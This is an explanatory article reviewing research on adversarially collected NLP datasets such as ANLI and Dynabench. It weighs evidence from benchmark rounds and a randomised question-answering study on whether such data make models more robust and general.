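# Whether adversarially collected datasets yield more robust and general models

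## How data are collected against a model, and what counts as robust and general

Adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets in which people write examples while a live model answers them, and earn a reward when the model answers wrongly. The method spread around 2019 among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. By then, models had reached near-human scores on some large datasets written by paid online workers, yet failed on modest variations of the same tasks. Researchers hoped that training on examples written to fool a model would push models away from shortcuts and towards skills that hold up on new inputs, and that testing on such examples would measure ability more accurately.

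Researchers disagree about how much adversarially collected data help. Some hold that training on such data makes models stronger in general. Others have found that it improves performance on adversarially written tests but worsens it elsewhere. Some later work holds that the benefit appears only after many rounds of writing and retraining. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models much weaker than current ones, so their results may not fully apply to the systems of 2026.

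### Annotation artifacts

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In extractive question answering, a system must mark the words in a passage that answer a question. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used dataset of this kind, with 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions in their own words, with copy-and-paste switched off. This is standard data collection because the workers did not see any model's answers.

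In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one is that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradictory one is that she is not taking money for any of them.

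All of these are correct, but they follow habits. Workers in a hurry write a true statement by making the premise vaguer, one that might be true by adding a purpose, and a false one by adding "not". Over hundreds of thousands of examples, these habits become annotation artifacts, which are patterns in the writing that let a model predict the label without solving the task. Some artifacts come from the instructions. In the SNLI guidelines, the sample true statement for two dogs running through a field used the words "animals outdoors", and both words later ranked among the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

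A model can therefore score well without comparing the two texts. A simple word-based classifier was given only the hypotheses and labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three models that received both texts. The best correctly labelled 93.4% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% of the rest. Question answering also has shortcuts. If a question begins with "when" and the passage contains one date, a system can pick the date and ignore everything else.

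The problem persists. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" as the words that a hypothesis-only model associates with contradiction, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artifacts in examples written by language models instead of people.

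### One round of collection

Four models recur in the experiments, and any of them can serve as the adversary model, the one that writers try to fool. BiDAF (2016) is a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, and it learns question answering largely from question-answer pairs. BERT (Google, 2018) is a transformer, a network that relates all the words of a text to one another at once. It first learns to fill in blanked-out words in a very large body of text (pretraining), and researchers then adjust it to a task with a smaller labelled dataset (fine-tuning). RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) keeps BERT's design but was pretrained for longer on more text. ELECTRA (2020) is a transformer pretrained to spot words that a smaller model has swapped into a text.

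*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure. A worker reads the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, writes five questions and highlights the answer to each in the passage. A live model, BERT for some workers and ELECTRA for others, answers the same questions, and it fails a question if its answer overlaps too little with the worker's. The worker earns a base payment of 75 cents for the five questions, plus 15 cents for each one that fools the model, so fooling it on all five doubles the pay.

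People then check the questions, because a writer can also "defeat" a model by highlighting the wrong answer or asking a question the passage doesn't answer. Kaushik and colleagues gave about a fifth of the questions to a separate group of workers, who judged whether each was answerable and correctly answered. The researchers discarded all of a writer's work when at least 20% of that writer's checked examples failed.

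The inference version, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), adds retraining. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but led the model to choose another. The writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. For example, one passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis, that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, contradicts the passage, but the model chose entailment. Two people then checked the label. One agreed with the writer and the other chose neutral, so a third person broke the tie in the writer's favour. At the end of the round, the researchers trained a new model on the collected examples and older data, and the writers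 tried to fool that model in the next round.

The fooling rate is the share of examples that the adversary gets wrong and human checkers get right. In Nie and colleagues' first round, the model's label differed from the writer's in 29.7% of cases, but checkers confirmed the writer's label in only 18.3%, so more than a third of the apparent successes were not confirmed. Studies also differ in which examples they keep. Nie and colleagues included examples that the model had answered correctly in the training set, but allowed only confirmed errors in the test set. "Adversarial training data" therefore often contains many examples that did not fool the model.

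### When an answer counts as wrong

For inference, a label is either right or wrong. Extracted answers are harder to judge because two people may mark slightly different spans and both be right. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that people matched a reference answer exactly on 77.0% of SQuAD's test questions, and that the mismatches came mostly from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". They therefore also used a score that gives credit for overlap. Precision P is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and the score combines them:

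F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rule that the model wins if its F1 is above 40%, and Kaushik and colleagues adopted the threshold. Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City". Two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, or 80%. The answer would score 0 on exact match, but under the 40% rule the model wins and the writer must try another question.

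The rule is lenient and errs in both directions. If the reference is "19 October 1512" and the model marks "19 October 1515" elsewhere in the passage, two of three words match, F1 is 0.67, and the model wins with the wrong date. If the reference is just "gravity", a five-word answer that includes that word scores only 0.33, and the writer gets the bonus even though the model found the right place.

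### Fixed adversaries, retrained adversaries and filters

Kaushik and colleagues kept their adversary models unchanged, which makes their collection static. A writer who finds that a fixed model is bad at arithmetic can keep asking arithmetic questions throughout the study. In dynamic adversarial data collection, researchers retrain the adversary on the new data after each round, so old tricks should stop working and writers have a reason to look for new weaknesses. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) compares standard, static and dynamic collection on the same premises, and both adversarial versions start from the same RoBERTa model. This isolates the effect of retraining better than the rounds run by Nie and colleagues, who also switched from BERT to RoBERTa after the first round and widened the range of source texts in the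 third.

Adversarial filtering starts from a finished dataset and removes the examples that are easy for a model to predict, without anyone writing new ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed and applied to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers. They then split the remaining data at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the other. An example's predictability score is the fraction of its predictions that were correct. The algorithm deletes the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a set threshold, and repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest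 until the dataset reaches its target size or too few examples pass the threshold. SNLI shrank from about 550,000 examples to 182,000, and model accuracy on it fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that removing examples from a dataset may create new artifacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a sign that the example is not a contradiction. Filtering out easy examples can also remove useful knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal.

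### Four meanings of "more robust"

A claim that a dataset makes models more robust is incomplete without the test used to measure the improvement. A model may do better on new examples from the same adversarial collection, on adversarial examples written to fool a different model, on test data collected in the standard way, or on out-of-domain tests, whose texts or writing process differ from those of the training data. Doing better on out-of-domain tests comes closest to what people usually mean by a general model.

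Robustness and generality can differ within a single experiment. Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT and, for comparison, on the same number written without a model. The table gives the average F1 over ten runs.

| Sense of "robust" | Test questions | Standard training data | Adversarial training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same adversarial collection | New questions that fooled BERT | 65.3 | 71.2 |
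| Other adversary model | Questions from Bartolo and colleagues that fooled RoBERTa | 23.4 | 32.2 |
| Ordinary test data | Questions written without a model | 88.9 | 84.8 |
| Out-of-domain test | SQuAD | 82.2 | 77.6 |

The same training set improves results in the upper two rows and worsens them in the lower two. The categories also overlap. DROP, a reading test with much numerical reasoning, counts as out-of-domain here, but it includes only questions that an existing model had answered wrongly. Training on the adversarial data gave the higher DROP score, 46.8 against 38.9 for the standard data. SQuAD's question writers, like those of the standard training data, worked without a model, so SQuAD is not quite a neutral test either.

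Filtering produces similarly mixed results. Training on the filtered SNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88.4% to 94.1% on the non-entailment cases in one part of HANS, a test whose sentence pairs share so many words that a model relying on overlap will make mistakes. But accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on a set of examples about who did what to whom.

### Why no gain is guaranteed

Generalizing from one test to another requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual assumption, called covariate shift, is that the frequency of the inputs, p(x), varies between domains while the probability of answer y given input x, p(y|x), stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues remark that few papers in language processing state this assumption, though most proceed as if it held. It can fail, for example when a word that is an insult on one forum is a friendly greeting on another. A filter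 trained on the first forum will then misclassify the greeting on the second.

Without some assumption about how labels in a new domain relate to the training data, no method of collecting data can guarantee an improvement there. The training data doesn't determine the labels of inputs it never covered, so for any trained model there is a possible domain, consistent with every training example, in which the model gets all of those inputs wrong. When a question that BERT got wrong is added to the training data with its correct answer, how much it helps in other domains depends on how the answers there are related to it.

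Even the same-answer assumption does not guarantee success in a new domain by itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that has labelled examples from one domain and only unlabelled ones from another. They considered two further conditions: the inputs of the two domains are similar, and some classifier available to the learner makes few errors on both. The same-answer assumption combined with only one of these conditions still does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the assumption is redundant once both conditions hold, so it helps less than its popularity suggests.

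Ben David and colleagues also studied one remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new domain. They showed that this reweighting can greatly improve results on one task and badly hurt them on another, even when the two tasks look identical from the training data. Their theorem does not cover adversarial collection, which adds new examples instead of reweighting old ones. But adversarial collection also changes the mix of training inputs, shifting it towards inputs that one particular model got wrong, which may not resemble the inputs of a new domain.

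## The case for adversarial data: examples that fool a model teach it what it lacks

The case for adversarial training data assumes that data collected in the standard way contain shortcuts, which models learn. An example that people get right but a model gets wrong is supposed to break one of these shortcuts. Training on many such examples should then force the model to use other features of the text, because the shortcut no longer works. Those features should carry over to new inputs because they are closer to what the text means. Nie and colleagues argue similarly that where a dataset is biased, people can use the bias to fool the model, and each success gives a useful training example until the bias is gone.

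The first two claims rest on observation. Gururangan and colleagues showed both in 2018, and the pattern persists in much newer models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from both texts of an inference example and asked for a label anyway. Human readers find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to judge. On MNLI, a dataset collected in the standard way that extends SNLI's task to many kinds of writing, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 72.8%. Guessing among three labels already gives 33.3%, so the relevant figure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

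R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance)

For RoBERTa this is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72%. Seven large language models that answered without reasoning first and were not fine-tuned on MNLI for the study retained between 36% and 70%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also checked whether the models were just remembering a well-known dataset. They took sentences that Wikipedia editors had written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). With the full text, they labelled 93–98% of the cue-free pairs correctly. These pairs were easy, because the researchers kept only those on which every label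 matched the intended one. Still, the result suggests that current models can exploit shortcuts without depending on them, which makes reliance on shortcuts a less pressing problem than it was for BERT.

The other three claims began as conjectures. Nie and colleagues remark that a bias lets people fool the model. The argument depends on the converse, that people who fool the model have found a bias, which doesn't follow. A model may also fail because it lacks a fact, can't do a sum, or reads an ambiguous sentence differently from the writer. Training on these failures won't necessarily teach the model to rely on meaning, because it may learn the new examples as exceptions or pick up habits that the adversarial writers share.

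### Adversarial NLI, round by round

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) on this argument. They trained the first adversary on SNLI and MNLI. For the second, they added the examples from round 1 and FEVER, a set of factual claims paired with evidence. For the third, they also added the examples from round 2.

| Round | Adversary model | Source of premises | Training examples | Test examples | Model wrong, before checking | Fooling rate |
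|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speeches, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

In the last two rounds, writers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. The system picked one at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. Writers needed 3.4 attempts on average to fool the model in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and the time per confirmed example rose from 199 to 355 seconds. The fooling rate rose slightly in round 3 because the new source texts were harder for the model, but on the Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%. The switch from BERT to RoBERTa must account for part of the drop in the fooling rate after round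 1.

When two checkers agreed on a different label from the writer, their label replaced the writer's and the example went into the training set only. When nobody agreed, the researchers discarded the example. They reserved some writers for the test sets so that a model could not score higher by learning those writers' habits. They also balanced the three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%.

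The table gives the percent accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa after training on different mixtures. The MNLI scores come from its "matched" development set, which has the same kinds of text as MNLI's training data.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, adding round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
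| BERT, adding rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| BERT, adding all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, adding FEVER and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

The zero in the first row is by design, because the first test contains only examples that this model got wrong. Adding the adversarial data raised accuracy on all three adversarial tests by a wide margin, but the gains came mostly from each round's own data. After training on rounds 1 and 2, BERT still scored 33.4% on round 3, which is what guessing would give, and it rose well above chance only after training on examples from round 3 itself. The third round's new source texts may explain part of this, but adding round 1 also raised accuracy on the second test only from 28.9% to 32.6%, even though both rounds use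 the same kind of Wikipedia passages.

Some of the test examples came from writers whose work was kept out of the training data. A RoBERTa trained without any ANLI data did about equally well on these examples (31.4%) and on the whole test set (31.1%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on these examples and 53.7% overall. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, and it is small beside the total gain, but it appeared only after the model had trained on other writers' adversarial examples. A RoBERTa given only the hypotheses also scored within three points of the full model on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the tests, but it may also reflect artifacts in the new data.

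### Gains outside the adversarial tests

Adding ANLI to the training data barely changed accuracy on the older tests. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI with or without it and gained 0.2 points on MNLI, while BERT lost about a point on MNLI. Nie and colleagues correctly report that training with their data produced the best results then known on both tests, including 92.9% on SNLI against a previous record of 91.6%. But the same RoBERTa had already beaten that record with 92.6% on standard data alone, so the adversarial examples account for little of the improvement.

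Adding adversarial data also makes a training set larger, which can help by itself. To control for size, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI. In the smaller of their two comparisons, accuracy on the ANLI development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1 and by 15 to 17 points for the other rounds. Accuracy went from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI and from 89.8% to 90.3% on MNLI. They conclude that models learn more per example from adversarial data than from "normally collected" data. The evidence for this is strong on adversarial tests, but on ordinary tests it shows only that swapping the data did no harm. That weaker result is still useful, because Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering study found losses on ordinary tests when adversarial data replaced standard data entirely.

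ANLI's best evidence that adversarial training transfers to standard benchmarks is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned only on ANLI's 163,000 examples. It scored 86.3% on MNLI, about as well as BERT trained on 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI. This is partly because RoBERTa is the stronger model, and it reached 90.8% when trained on the standard data. On SNLI, the ANLI-only model scored 83.5%, nine points below RoBERTa trained on the standard data. Adversarial data can therefore teach much of the ordinary task, though less of it than standard data do.

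Nie and colleagues then used tests built to expose particular weaknesses, tuning each model on a test's development set before scoring it. Adding ANLI to the training mix raised RoBERTa's score from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on pairs containing antonyms. On SNLI-Hard, the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, RoBERTa's score rose from 84.5% to 84.7%. It gained at most 0.3 points on examples with a misleading negation and lost about half a point where the two texts shared many words.

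The model improved most on numbers. If adversarial examples worked by breaking shortcuts, the largest gains should have been on SNLI-Hard, negation and word overlap, which target known shortcuts. A linguist sorted 500 development examples from each round by the reasoning they required, and 38% of those from round 1 and 32% from round 2 involved numbers or quantities. The simplest explanation is that the writers discovered that the models were bad at arithmetic and dates, wrote many examples that required them, and the models improved at both. This supports the idea that adversarial examples teach a model what it lacks, but learning a missing skill is different from unlearning a shortcut, and a dataset would have to cover each missing skill.

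ANLI gives strong evidence that adversarial data improves robustness in one of the four senses, performance on new examples from the same adversarial collection. The evidence is weak for performance on adversarial examples written against a different model, since BERT gained little on rounds written against RoBERTa until it had trained on those rounds. Results on ordinary test data held steady when models trained on a mix of old and new data. On out-of-domain tests, models improved, but only on a few skills.

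### Why an example fools a model

Some ANLI examples fit the theory. In one, the passage says that a university hospital in Australia "will integrate" care, education and research, and the hypothesis is that the hospital has still not integrated them. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model chose contradiction. A model that associates "not" with contradiction would make this mistake, and training on the example should weaken the association.

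Other examples fool the model because it lacks a piece of common knowledge or does not apply it, not because it relied on a shortcut, meaning a misleading pattern in the training data. In one, a news report describes a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The model labeled the pair neutral. By the linguist's count, 58% of the examples required outside facts or reasoning of this kind.

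In another example, a man answering a survey "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both checkers called this a contradiction, because in conversation "some" suggests "not all". The model chose entailment, which is correct in formal logic, since anyone who has given all has given some. Training on this example teaches the model a convention of everyday speech that the task's definition of entailment arguably doesn't require.

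In an even odder example, the passage describes the horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis claims that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The writer explained that this was true because the year was 2019, and the checkers agreed. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that correctly rejects the hypothesis is marked wrong.

The linguist flagged only 3% to 4% of the examples as ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Checkers and writers also agreed about as well as in SNLI. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the three rounds, against 0.70 for SNLI. But Nie and colleagues computed it on the development and test sets, after discarding the examples on which the checkers had failed to confirm the writer, so it is weak evidence about the unfiltered data.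 The share of the model's apparent errors that checkers did not confirm rose from 38% in round 1 to about half in rounds 2 and 3. As the model improved, more of its apparent errors came from disputed or mistaken labels. A project that skips the checking, or checks only a sample, will put many of these into its training data.

A model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI gives indirect evidence of how many of the confirmed errors break a shortcut. It is right about 62% of the time on MNLI because the hypotheses there contain cues to the label. If ANLI's writers had fooled the target model mainly by using those cues against it, the hypothesis-only model should score far below chance on their examples. It scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, at or slightly below chance, so the cues no longer helped but were not, on the whole, misleading. A mixture of examples that exploit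 the cues and examples that succeed by other means would produce that result. The test does not cover other shortcuts, such as judging by how many words the premise and hypothesis share.

Supporters' one good reply comes from Nie and colleagues, who compared training sets of equal size. Confirmed errors were much more useful than unchecked examples, whose value fell to nothing in the later rounds. Confirmed errors therefore carry information the model can use, whatever makes them fool it, but that information may not help beyond tests made in the same way.

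### Dynabench and the moving benchmark

ANLI's three rounds were the starting point for Dynabench, a larger programme that Facebook's AI researchers launched in September 2020. On its website, anyone could try to fool a current model. The launch post, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), claimed that how easily people fool a system is a better indicator of its quality than performance on a fixed test.

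In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued that fixed tests become too easy as models improve. GLUE's creators had described their 2018 collection of language tasks as beyond the reach of existing methods, but models saturated it within a year. If researchers instead collect each new round of examples against the best current models, the test gets harder as models improve, and the examples can train the next generation. Kiela and colleagues also argued that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems that people will rely on in critical settings.

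The platform opened with four tasks:

- natural language inference, with 170,294 examples, nearly all of them from ANLI
- hate speech detection, with 41,255
- question answering, with 36,406
- sentiment analysis, with 19,975

For natural language inference, a fourth round used two models of different design as joint adversaries, so that the data would depend less on the weaknesses of either. In the sentiment project, workers who edited a real product or service review produced more varied sentences than workers who started from a blank page.

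Kiela and colleagues report fooling rates of 33% to 44% for the four tasks and conclude that language processing was "far from solved". They warn that the rates are not comparable between tasks, because the interfaces and adversaries differed. The 33% for inference is also much higher than the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues found over the first three rounds. Those rounds supply almost all the examples, so the 33% probably describes only the fourth round.

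They were more cautious about training on the data than the launch post was about testing with it. They wrote that having a model in the loop is obviously useful for evaluation, but that "it's less clear" whether the data are useful for training in general, and they recommended mixing them with ordinary and preferably naturally occurring text. They accepted that writers might fix on one weakness while models forgot what earlier rounds had taught them, and proposed testing on every round, old and new. They conceded that nobody can collect data against a model that doesn't exist yet, but hoped that several good models together would be close enough to the true boundary between right and wrong answers for the examples to stay useful. They estimated that an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, against $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and argued that the extra money would be a bargain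 if the tests lasted longer.

The platform later became a general host for benchmarks. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload whole models, which the platform ran and scored on memory use and speed as well as accuracy. *Dynatask* (2022) added a framework for creating new tasks. Facebook then handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its hardware speed tests. At the handover, MLCommons reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 examples.

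MLCommons, Dynabench's new owner, promoted adversarial collection with a workshop in July 2022. In the announcement, it conceded that such data often consist of "unusual corner cases" and need to be combined with real-world examples to be truly effective. Critics were making a similar point by then. The goals listed on an undated MLCommons planning page, *Data-centric ML*, include three new Dynabench tasks a year, better support for experiments with large language models, and finding a sustainable source of funding.

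Some of Dynabench's later work was not adversarial. The first BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, used the platform to receive and rank entries, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). By 2026 the contest's leaderboard was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, according to Jaap Jumelet's page there.

### Where current models stand on ANLI

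ANLI has held up well as a benchmark. In 2020 GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored barely above chance on it. In 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer models on ANLI's three test sets, along with the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over the three rounds, and the share of its above-chance performance that remained after all nouns were deleted, on ANLI and on MNLI.

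| Model | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns, ANLI | Kept without nouns, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 26% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 23% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 19% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 25% | 49% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 56.1% | 24% | 72% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 25% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | 14% | 68% |

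Several of the language models beat a RoBERTa trained on all of ANLI, though none of them was trained on ANLI for this study. The scores are probably below what the best current systems can reach, because the list leaves out some of the strongest systems of 2026 and every language model except Grok 4.7 had no reasoning mode or ran with it switched off. Grok 4.7 was the only model that did better on ANLI than on MNLI, but it answered only the first 400 items of each task.

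The middle column supports adversarial collection as a way to write tests. Every model that answered directly lost most of its advantage over guessing once the nouns were removed, so ANLI offers far fewer surface cues than MNLI. ANLI has also lasted seven years as a test, which fits the prediction that adversarial data would wear out more slowly, though it has done so as a fixed set, without the further rounds that Dynabench's founders thought necessary. It is harder to judge how much models can still improve on it, because a model that reasons correctly will never reach 100% if the test sets contain labels like the ones for the survey and for *Toolbox Murders*.

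## The case against: a randomised study finds gains mainly on adversarial tests

Nie and colleagues compared ANLI with SNLI and MNLI, which different people had written years earlier, using other texts and instructions. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Kaushik and colleagues removed these differences by randomly assigning workers in the same project to write either adversarial or standard questions about the same passages. They found that training on adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests and usually worsened them elsewhere.

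### Random assignment and matched training sets

Of the 984 workers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The study randomly assigned each writer to fool BERT, fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages for the same base pay, and their terms differed only in the bonus for fooling a model. If writers had chosen their own task, the most inventive might have picked one with a bonus, and the data would then have reflected who wrote the questions as much as how they were collected. Each group produced about 50,000 questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

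Before collection began, the researchers fine-tuned both adversaries on 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real queries to Google's search engine. The two models performed about equally well on further questions of that kind, with exact match scores of 73.1% for BERT and 74.2% for ELECTRA.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three training sets for each adversary. If two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, the first set contains those two. The second contains two chosen at random from the same five questions, whether or not they fooled BERT, and the third contains two chosen at random from the questions a standard writer wrote about that passage. Each set therefore has the same number of questions on each passage, for a total of 11,300 training questions per set for BERT and 14,600 for ELECTRA. The sets exclude passages on which no question fooled the model.

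The random adversarial set helps separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. Trying may change what people write even when they fail. If training on the random set has the same effect as training on the fooling set, the effect comes from the attempt, but if only the fooling set has it, the effect comes from the model's errors.

The separation is less clean than it sounds. BERT, as it stood during collection, gave the exact answer to 29.6% of the test questions in the random adversarial set, so most of that set also consists of questions it missed. On the standard questions about the same passages, it scored 32.5%. The bonus seems to have made the questions only slightly harder for BERT, and even that difference is probably inflated, because the researchers kept only the passages on which an adversarial writer had succeeded at least once.

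### Gains on other adversarial tests

The researchers fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the resulting models on the questions from *Beat the AI*, which other writers had composed to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the average exact match score and standard deviation over the ten runs for the sets built around BERT.

| Model trained | Test written against | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
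|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.3 | 12.8 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 30.2 ± 1.6 | 31.3 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF | 46.3 ± 1.6 | 48.0 ± 1.4 | 40.0 ± 2.0 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 11.0 ± 2.6 | 12.4 ± 1.6 | 9.1 ± 0.7 |
| BERT | BERT | 14.6 ± 3.7 | 16.4 ± 3.0 | 14.0 ± 1.0 |
| BERT | BiDAF | 25.1 ± 6.5 | 29.6 ± 3.7 | 30.1 ± 1.2 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | 13.8 ± 3.7 | 14.8 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 0.6 |
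| ELECTRA | BERT | 18.8 ± 6.0 | 22.3 ± 2.9 | 17.8 ± 1.2 |
| ELECTRA | BiDAF | 29.1 ± 9.0 | 34.8 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 1.8 |

Training on the questions that had fooled BERT raised RoBERTa's scores by 6 to 10 points, a large improvement for a model that started from 12.8% on the hardest test. This is better evidence of transfer between adversaries than ANLI gave. The other two models gained little, and BERT did worse on the BiDAF test after training on these questions. The sets built around ELECTRA raised RoBERTa's scores by 4 to 6 points on the same tests and changed the other two models' scores by less than 3.

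In eight of the nine rows, the random adversarial questions did as well as or better than those that fooled the model. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model therefore does not make a training set more helpful on adversarial tests.

### Losses on most other tests

The study tested performance on other domains with the twelve datasets of MRQA, a 2019 contest that put existing question-answering data into one format. The table gives exact match scores for BERT and RoBERTa after training on the sets built around BERT. The last row is the unweighted average of the twelve datasets' scores.

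| Test | BERT, fooling | BERT, random | BERT, standard | RoBERTa, fooling | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| DROP (numerical reasoning) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| RelationExtraction (single facts) | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
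| RACE (school exams) | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA (science textbooks) | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two articles) | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA (news) | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz clues) | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
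| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

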